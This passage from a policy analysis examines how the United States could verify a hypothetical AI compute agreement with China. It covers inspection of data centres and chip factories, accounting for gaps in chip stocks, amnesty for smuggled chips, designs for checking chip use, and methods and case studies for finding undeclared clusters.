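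Verification should start with the largest sites. Zhangbei and Horinger, the Alibaba and Huawei data centres that Epoch AI has measured, together hold about 211,000 H100e, or 11% of China's stock at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues would place clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with their 120-day deadline for a complete register.

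Military sites would be the hardest to enter. Scher and colleagues would accept more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to a secret location. This might keep the location secret, but inspectors would still need a way to know that nobody had opened the container afterwards.

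### Monitoring factories and memory supply

Inspections show how many chips China has declared. To judge whether the declaration is complete, the United States needs an independent estimate of how many chips China has. For new chips, the best source for that estimate is the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 plants worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips.

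Scher and colleagues propose tracking each chip from the manufacture of its die and memory through packaging, testing and installation. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They cite the INF Treaty, which allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Gate checks would work much less well for AI chips, because thousands fit in an ordinary truck.

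Inspectors who counted only high-bandwidth memory would miss the half of Huawei's 2026 chips that use slower memory. Scher and colleagues list high-bandwidth memory among the first things to monitor, and it seems convenient to count because few companies make it and most AI chips need it.

Stockpiles cause a similar problem, because Huawei's TSMC dies and foreign memory would not appear in a Chinese plant's production records. The most useful place to count chips is probably the packaging line, where workers join dies to memory, wherever they were made. Inspectors there would still miss chips that left the line before inspections began.

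### Amnesty and buy-back for smuggled chips

Smuggled chips never pass through a Chinese factory, and their owners have reason to stay quiet because a company that admitted to having them could end up on an American blacklist. An amnesty would let owners register smuggled chips without punishment, and the US government could add an incentive such as a warranty or software support.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings with subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction. Epoch AI's median estimate of China's smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e. Buying them all would cost $16.5 billion at $25,000 per H100e, or $25 billion to $33 billion at the resale premiums Epoch AI reports.

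A buy-back could also fail to reduce uncovered compute, because the sellers could spend the money on Huawei Ascend chips. Monitored storage avoids this and costs less. Either scheme would need a cutoff date to stop smugglers from bringing in more chips to collect the reward. Nvidia could enforce the date by checking serial numbers against its sales records.

Every smuggled chip that an owner registered would improve the estimate of the rest. If owners registered 400,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, would be too low. But the companies that came forward would mostly have ordinary commercial uses for their chips, because someone running a secret military project has the least to gain from an amnesty.

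### How large a gap the accounts would reveal

With a register and production figures, the United States could do what nuclear inspectors do with plutonium and compare what should exist with what it can find:

gap = past production + imports − registered chips − retired chips.

The calculation below is for a hypothetical agreement that begins on 1 January 2027. It uses the estimates from earlier sections, counts smuggled chips as imports, and assumes the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output could be up to 20% too high or too low. It leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and chips that smaller Chinese companies made that year. The numbers of chips registered and retired are invented.

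| Item | H100e | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production through 2025 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 704,000–1.06 million |
| Legal imports through 2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Licensed H200s | 68,000 | 40,000–96,000 |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Registered | −2,600,000 | Counted |
| Retired, with certificates | −100,000 | Counted |
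| **Gap** | **272,000** | |

A gap of 272,000 H100e could mean that China had hidden enough chips for a secret run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or equally that the estimates were too high and it had declared everything. If the errors in the estimates are independent, their combined size means that the gap would have to exceed about 540,000 H100e before Washington could be confident that any chips were missing. Even with no gap, China could be hiding as many as 980,000.

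Better information about one source of chips helps less than one might hope:

| What the United States knows | Smallest gap it could notice | Most that a zero gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Today's estimates | 540,000 | 980,000 |
| Exact domestic production | 380,000 | 950,000 |
| Exact number of smuggled chips | 390,000 | 290,000 |
| Both | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Both numbers fall below 184,000 only in the last row. Access to Huawei's factory records would barely reduce the number of chips China could hide, because smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty on the high side. An amnesty might therefore help the United States more than those records would, although the United States would need both to rule out a run of that size.

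Factory monitoring would make the accounts for later years much better. If inspectors measured an annual output of 1 million H100e to within 1%, the new error would be only 10,000 a year. The old error would shrink as old chips wore out. If a quarter of them failed each year, the 980,000 would take about six years to fall below 184,000. (Chips that a state kept switched off in a warehouse would probably last longer.)

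### Three designs for checking use

After inspectors find the chips, they still need a way to check what the chips compute without learning the owner's secrets. The Oxford group, MIRI and a retrofit proposal circulated in 2026 take different approaches to this.

Harack and colleagues propose that each data centre produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from data. A commitment reveals nothing about the data, but it will not match if the owner later presents a different version. The verifying state would receive the commitments, and the owner would later load the real data into a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Programs there would check the data against the rules and report only the result. The commitments could come from the Confidential Computing features on existing chips or from new devices in the network.

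MIRI's draft relies more on human inspectors, who would have continuous access to declared sites and use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If these methods could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Once researchers had made remote checks secure, those checks could replace some of the inspectors.

The 2026 proposal does not require both countries to trust the same computer. Network taps would send commitments to the verifying state, while the data stayed with the owner. The verifying state would pick some commitments at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into a sealed room at its own site. Each country's own computers in the room would repeat the same calculation, and a result would leave only after both sides had compared their answers. Both countries would need to inspect only simple optical parts, such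 as a splitter that copies the light in a fibre. These contain no software or circuits that could hide a backdoor.

The designs differ most over how far chips can be trusted. Harack and colleagues think the security features already in some chips might be usable quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could break those features, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. The 2026 proposal goes further and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips that rivals can both trust. It cites nuclear arms controllers' failure over three decades to build jointly trusted electronics, except for extremely simple devices. That is a good reason to prefer its approach, but its taps are still at the design stage, and using them to monitor a large training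 run would require sampling very fast links between chips.

They also differ on hidden chips, which matter more for partial coverage. MIRI's treaty centres on finding and consolidating chips. Harack and colleagues rely on national intelligence to discourage incomplete declarations, and treat whether to exempt older or weaker chips as a political choice. The 2026 proposal leaves undeclared data centres out of its scope, so even if it worked perfectly, it would show only what happened on chips with a tap nearby.

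### Why Beijing resists

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip and told the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, said American lawmakers wanted tracking features on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

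Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials also feared H200 chips could acquire hidden vulnerabilities while passing through the United States on their way to China. According to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, the chips had to take this route because Washington wanted 25% of the sales and American law does not allow a direct fee on exports. Tang and Tran add that the route included an American testing laboratory.

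Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave a different explanation for the lack of sales in early 2026. He said Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry, Tom's Hardware reported. Both explanations could be true. If Beijing mainly fears spying, it might accept an agreement that uses simple devices made in China to a public design. If it mainly wants to protect Huawei, it has little reason to object to sensors on Ascends, since they would not reduce Huawei's sales. If it refused both, that would suggest another motive, such as keeping military work secret.

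Inspections create a further danger for China because a register of its data centres could be used to choose targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis, but a Chinese general would probably see this as a reason to refuse. American generals would have similar objections, because China would presumably sign only an agreement that put Chinese inspectors and Chinese-vetted devices in American data centres.

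### Terms that might fit partial coverage

One option is a declared ceiling on uncovered compute. China could keep some chips that nobody inspects, as long as they were too few for the violation that Washington fears. The ceiling would have to leave room for chips that the accounts could miss:

ceiling = chips needed for a violation − chips that could be hidden.

With the best accounts in the example above, this gives 184,000 − 110,000, or 74,000 H100e. The defence ministry's 50,000 chips from the opening example would fit under that ceiling. With today's estimates the result is negative, so no ceiling would be low enough. A ceiling also needs a time limit. The 50,000 chips alone could exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so Washington would have to lower the ceiling or find some other way to stop long runs. Beijing might object to lowering the ceiling every time training became more efficient.

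The United States could instead offer more access to its chips as coverage grew. It might license one H200 for each H100e of existing chips that China placed under use verification. If the H200s were verified too, a first round of 200,000 H200s would bring coverage of the end-2025 stock to 19% and reduce uncovered compute to 1.7 million H100e. Selling verified H200s without this condition would also raise the percentage covered, but it would not bring any existing chips under verification, so the reward should depend on the fall in uncovered compute rather than the percentage.

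This exchange rate would be very unfavorable to Washington. Getting from 1.9 million down to 184,000 would take about 1.7 million H200s, which would nearly double China's compute while Huawei kept adding new chips. Beijing could also expel the inspectors after the last delivery and keep the H200s. Rented capacity abroad would be a safer reward, since the host could cut it off. It is also unclear whether Beijing wants the chips enough. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, describes Beijing's limited H200 purchases as a reversible measure to buy time for a domestic replacement.

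A third possibility is to exempt every chip made before a certain date and verify all later ones. This would spare China the search for old chips, and coverage would rise as those chips wore out. But the exempt chips could support forbidden runs for years, and both countries would have a reason to build as many chips as possible before the date.

Negotiators could also let the armed forces keep their work secret but limit how they connect their chips. Inspectors would check the cables without examining the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text but not the updates of a large training run. On the earlier assumptions, one group of 128 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, less than a thousandth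 of Grok 4's total.

Military users could still run any finished model on these chips, and better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the limit. The users could also install faster cables after the inspectors left, so the site would need cameras or frequent visits. China would have to admit that the site existed and let foreigners into the building, which its armed forces may not accept.

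## Searching for undeclared clusters

Even if China registered its chips, the United States verified how each one was used, and the accounts for production and imports balanced exactly, up to 980,000 H100e could still be unreported under today's estimates. Checking the registered chips more carefully would not find the unreported ones, so the United States would have to search for them.

An undeclared cluster is a group of chips under one controller that the buyer state has not reported. Baker and colleagues divide these into clusters on separate sites and clusters inside known data centres, for example in a room missing from the plans. Chips scattered over many small sites also count as a cluster if one organisation controls them.

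Undeclared clusters are harder to detect than nuclear tests. Baker describes an international network of 300 sensor stations that detect the waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion. A training run gives off nothing that a distant sensor could recognise, so the verifying state would have to combine evidence from buildings, purchases and people.

### What each source of evidence can detect

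| Evidence | What it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment and waste heat at large sites | Does not show what the computers are doing |
| Power purchases | A large, steady load | Factories and ordinary data centres have them too |
| Equipment purchases | Chips, network cards or cooling systems with no declared destination | Buyers can act through other companies |
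| Financial records | Loans or spending that declared sites don't explain | The owner or its government can forge them |
| Procurement and court documents | Particular chips, buyers and sellers | Secret projects rarely advertise, and courts are slow |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff and declarations | Some staff can lie convincingly |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation they know about | Somebody has to be willing to report |
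| National intelligence | Any violation, without the buyer state's consent | Other states may not be able to check the evidence |

An H100 uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 184,000 of them, or roughly 260 MW. Satellites could look for the heavy power lines and large amount of cooling equipment that a site this size needs. Nearly all the electricity also turns into heat, which infrared cameras may detect. But a large aluminium smelter can use more power, and 260 MW is only about 0.02% of China's average electricity demand. A secret data centre would also look much like a commercial one from above. Satellite images are therefore better for listing suspicious sites than for deciding which of them break the rules.

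Specialised equipment is more revealing than electricity use because it has fewer other purposes. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an inventory at a Shanghai data centre that included more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards. Servers built for training often have about one such card per AI chip, so the site could have held roughly 10,000 chips, though some of the cards may have been spares or for other machines.

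The same investigation shows how ambiguous financial records can be. One leasing deal covered 1,024 chips with a total speed of 989 petaFLOP per second, or just under 10^15 FLOP per second each. That speed matches both the H100, which the United States has never freely allowed China to buy, and the H800, which China could import legally until October 2023. The records do not show which chips were in the servers or how they entered the country.

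Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier information and financial audits as supplements, because a determined state could evade each of them. However, evading one can make another more effective. For example, hiding a data centre from satellites may require unusual construction, which involves more contractors who could reveal it.

### How many people would have to keep the secret

The other three sources depend more on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could each help detect every kind of violation, including undeclared clusters. A secret cluster needs researchers, officials to approve it, construction and maintenance crews, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Some of these people might not know they were helping to break an agreement, but might still know something that contradicted their government's declaration.

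To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the buyer state regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifying state controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also check declarations about their own work without taking confidential files out of the building. Paying whistleblowers may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded $600 million in 2023. But a Chinese engineer who reported to the United States without Beijing's permission would take a much greater risk than an American reporting a bank.

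As an illustration, suppose each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project. The chance that at least one of *n* insiders reports it is

1 − 0.995^n.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each of 287 insiders had a 0.5% chance of exposing an undeclared cluster, the overall chance of exposure would be 76%. With 30 insiders, it would be 14%. The 0.5% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each person's chance were 0.1%, 287 insiders would give only a 25% chance of exposure.

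Insiders' decisions to report are probably not independent, because the same government chooses, watches and threatens everyone on the project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its vetting works so well that nobody would ever report, and a 50% chance that each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance of exposure with 287 insiders falls from 76% to 47%, and adding more people would never raise it above 50%.

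AI automation could reduce the number of insiders. If AI systems did most of the programming and ran most of the experiments, a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need a few dozen. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also raise the possibility of requiring the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations. A government could have the reporting behaviour removed, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

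Using domestic chips may make a secret project easier to find. Training on Ascends takes more machines and more software work than training on Nvidia chips, so a secret Ascend project would probably need more people.

### Where a violator would cheat

A verification scheme is only about as effective as its weakest part. In the earlier example, the violator built an undeclared cluster because the verifying state had only a 20% chance of finding it. Doubling that chance would raise the overall chance of detection to 40%, while better checks on verified chips would add very little.

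This assumes that the violator considers only the risk of getting caught. Baker and colleagues note that a violator may accept a higher risk if the safer route costs much more. Frontier training on Ascends is slow and expensive, so China might be tempted to misuse verified H200s even if that were easier to detect. A violator may also misjudge the risks, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some verification methods secret.

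They also acknowledge an exception for small violations spread across several routes. Suppose China needs 184,000 chips for a forbidden run, and the United States would have a 50% chance of finding them in one undeclared cluster. China could instead put a third in a smaller hidden cluster, take a third from unexplained time on declared chips, and falsely describe what the last third is doing. If each part has an independent 10% chance of detection, the United States has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of noticing at least one, so splitting the run helps China. If each part has a 25% chance, the total rises to 58%, and splitting makes detection more likely than using one cluster.

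A cluster split into small parts can be much harder to detect because each part may fall within the errors of power sensors and production estimates. But the violator then has to coordinate the parts, and a single informed official could reveal all of them.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose, again as an illustration, that American analysts think there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden cluster, and they have a search method with a 60% chance of finding one if it exists. The search finds nothing. There was an 8% chance that a cluster existed and the search missed it, and an 80% chance that there was no cluster at all. The probability of a hidden cluster is now

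8% ÷ (8% + 80%) ≈ 9%.

The search has cut the probability by more than half. A second, equally good and independent search would lower it to about 4%, and getting below 1% would take four searches in total.

Those searches would have to rely on different kinds of evidence. If satellite photographs missed a cluster because it was inside an ordinary-looking factory, more photographs would probably miss it too. Interviews with suppliers of cooling equipment would add more, because they could reveal the cluster regardless of how the building looked.

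Searches also raise false alarms. If this search wrongly reported a cluster 5% of the time when none existed, a positive result would raise the probability that a cluster exists from 20% to 75%. That would justify demanding to inspect the site, but perhaps not ending the agreement. Baker and colleagues propose first requesting an explanation, then moving on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns or penalties if doubts remain.

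### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The best-known failure to find undeclared facilities comes from Iraq. In the 1980s, Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. Some of this work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors were already visiting. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

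Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The Additional Protocol that followed in 1997 gives inspectors easier access to suspicious sites and requires states to declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones. An equivalent rule for chips would let inspectors into not only the rooms with registered chips but also the registered data centre's unused halls and neighbouring buildings.

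A chip inspectorate would probably need tips from national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA does. States with weaker intelligence services would have to decide whether to trust American or Chinese tips.

Baker adds that every weapons programme the older inspections missed was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is less reassuring for AI, because those programmes took years, which left time for a war, a defector or a change of government to expose or end them. A hidden cluster of 184,000 H100e could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in three months.

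### How smuggling cases came to light

Chip smuggling provides more recent evidence of how quickly hidden hardware is discovered. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, quoted by Epoch AI, the front company had nowhere to store or use the huge number of servers it was buying. A simple comparison of its purchases with its space should have raised suspicion. The Commerce Department put shipments to the company on hold, but the public did not hear of the allegations until the indictment, long afterwards.

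Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by the Korean news site iNews24, American officials visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 and found advanced chips still in their boxes, which they took as a sign that the chips might be going to China.

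Imports continued after the visit. In the year from December 2024, a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one supplier, according to the same account. Bloomberg reports at least $4.6 billion for the whole period since 2023, so the timing is uncertain. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company on 23 November 2026, about two years after officials saw the boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its founder, Alice Huang, left in August 2025.

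Journalists found much of the evidence inside China. In mid-November, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had found evidence of a smuggling network of Chinese companies centred on Alice Huang. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reported that one company had offered a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and that the lender's filing included the rack's serial number. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. Each rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg.

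*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) explains that reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte would not name its first buyer, and nobody has established how the rack reached China. The company that pledged the rack describes its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary business. The second company had listed a server with Blackwell chips and 32 servers with H200s in documents for a loan in late 2025.

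The delays in these cases vary a great deal:

| Evidence | Date of the activity | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers that prosecutors trace to China | April–May 2025 | After November 2025 | At least five months |
| Blackwell server listed in loan documents | Late 2025 | November 2026 | About a year |
| Leased servers in the Reuters records | May–December 2024 | November 2026 | About two years or more |
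| GB300 rack | Loan filing in November 2026 | November 2026 | Weeks after the filing, but its arrival date is unknown |

These are delays before the public found out, and governments may have known sooner. The hold on Supermicro's shipments and the visit to Megaspeed show that American officials sometimes did. Officials have also stopped some shipments in time. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Florida case in which agents intercepted 50 H200s, though the group had already exported 400 older chips.

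A violation can also go ahead after raising suspicion. Epoch AI describes one smuggler's $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the sale.

A careful verifying state should therefore not assume it could find and stop a hidden run within 90 days. If it needed a year, the number of unverified chips it could tolerate for a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall from 184,000 to 45,000, as calculated earlier. If it needed two years, the number would be about 23,000, and verification would have to cover about 99% of China's 1.9 million chips. A treaty with inspections might work faster than export enforcement, but nobody has tested one.

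Past smuggling cases could also make detection look easier than it would be for domestic chips. Nvidia servers have foreign makers, serial numbers, sales records and, often, American suppliers whom prosecutors can investigate. Ownership records can also help. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that two of Nvidia's American customers have Chinese owners, though that doesn't show they smuggled anything. But an Ascend chip sent from a Chinese factory to a Chinese military site may leave no record outside China.

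Finding one GB300 rack proves that banned chips reached the data centre, but it doesn't show whether a large undeclared cluster exists there or elsewhere. One rack is equivalent to about 170 H100s, so a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take around 1,100 racks.

### Tracking chips or finding sites

Researchers disagree about whether to concentrate on tracking chips from the factory or finding the buildings that hold them. Baker and colleagues put more weight on tracking. They propose that the verifying state check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly exempting people who own only a few. Tracking could still work if a violator spread its chips over many small sites, which would be very hard to find.

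Scher and colleagues combine factory tracking with a search for older chips, while Harack and colleagues rely more on national intelligence. Relying on intelligence requires less access to Chinese factories, but it deters China only if Beijing believes American agencies would find undeclared sites.

Tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet. By the end of 2026, China will have about 2.8 million H100e, counting only Huawei's new output. If tracking began then, Huawei made 1 million H100e a year, and no old chips wore out, tracked chips would not make up half the total until late 2029. Until then, the United States would depend heavily on finding sites and on persuading owners to register old chips. Tracking would have to start soon for its advantages to matter, because every year of delay adds to the stock that inspectors must search for.

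A more ambitious option is to make undeclared chips useless. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence. A hidden cluster would soon stop working properly, even if nobody found it. But inspectors would still have to find chip factories and any older chips without this lock, and the lock would have to withstand attacks by a state with full access to the hardware.

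China would also have a reason to refuse if the United States could withhold the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that the buyer state could issue its own licences from a small number of chips that the verifying state monitors. The verifying state could then see each licence but not block it.

### Whether verified commercial chips help the search

Verifying commercial chips could help analysts by leaving fewer innocent explanations for what they see. Suppose China has 100 large data centres and one contains a secret cluster. Inspectors who could visit ten at random would have a 10% chance of picking the right one. If China registered and fully verified 95 of the innocent ones, only five would remain unverified, and inspectors could visit them all.

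New exports of verified chips shorten the list of suspect sites only if old sites close or join the scheme as a result. If China built another 25 data centres and filled them with verified H200s, inspectors could rule those out, but they would still have the original 100 to search. The new chips also wouldn't explain any of the unexplained power use elsewhere.

A growing commercial industry could make hidden clusters harder to find. More companies would have ordinary reasons to order transformers, cooling systems and network equipment, and more engineers would have ordinary reasons to know how to train large models. An order for 10,000 network cards from an unregistered company would stand out if verification covered nearly all chips, but almost all of China's AI chips are unverified today, so the order might come from another commercial data centre.

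Registered companies could be more useful for tracking people. If an agreement included interviews, inspectors could ask employees where former colleagues had gone, and notice if a group of experienced training engineers had left for jobs that nobody would describe. This would be weak evidence on its own, since people also leave to start companies, but it could help inspectors decide where to look.

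An unexplained model would be stronger evidence. If China's armed forces used a model that seemed to need 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no declared run came close, the computation must have happened somewhere else, unless the military had adapted a commercial model or trained on its outputs, which would take much less hidden compute. Baker and colleagues also warn that a secret model's effects might not become visible until it had caused harm or given its owner an advantage, particularly if the owner used it only internally.
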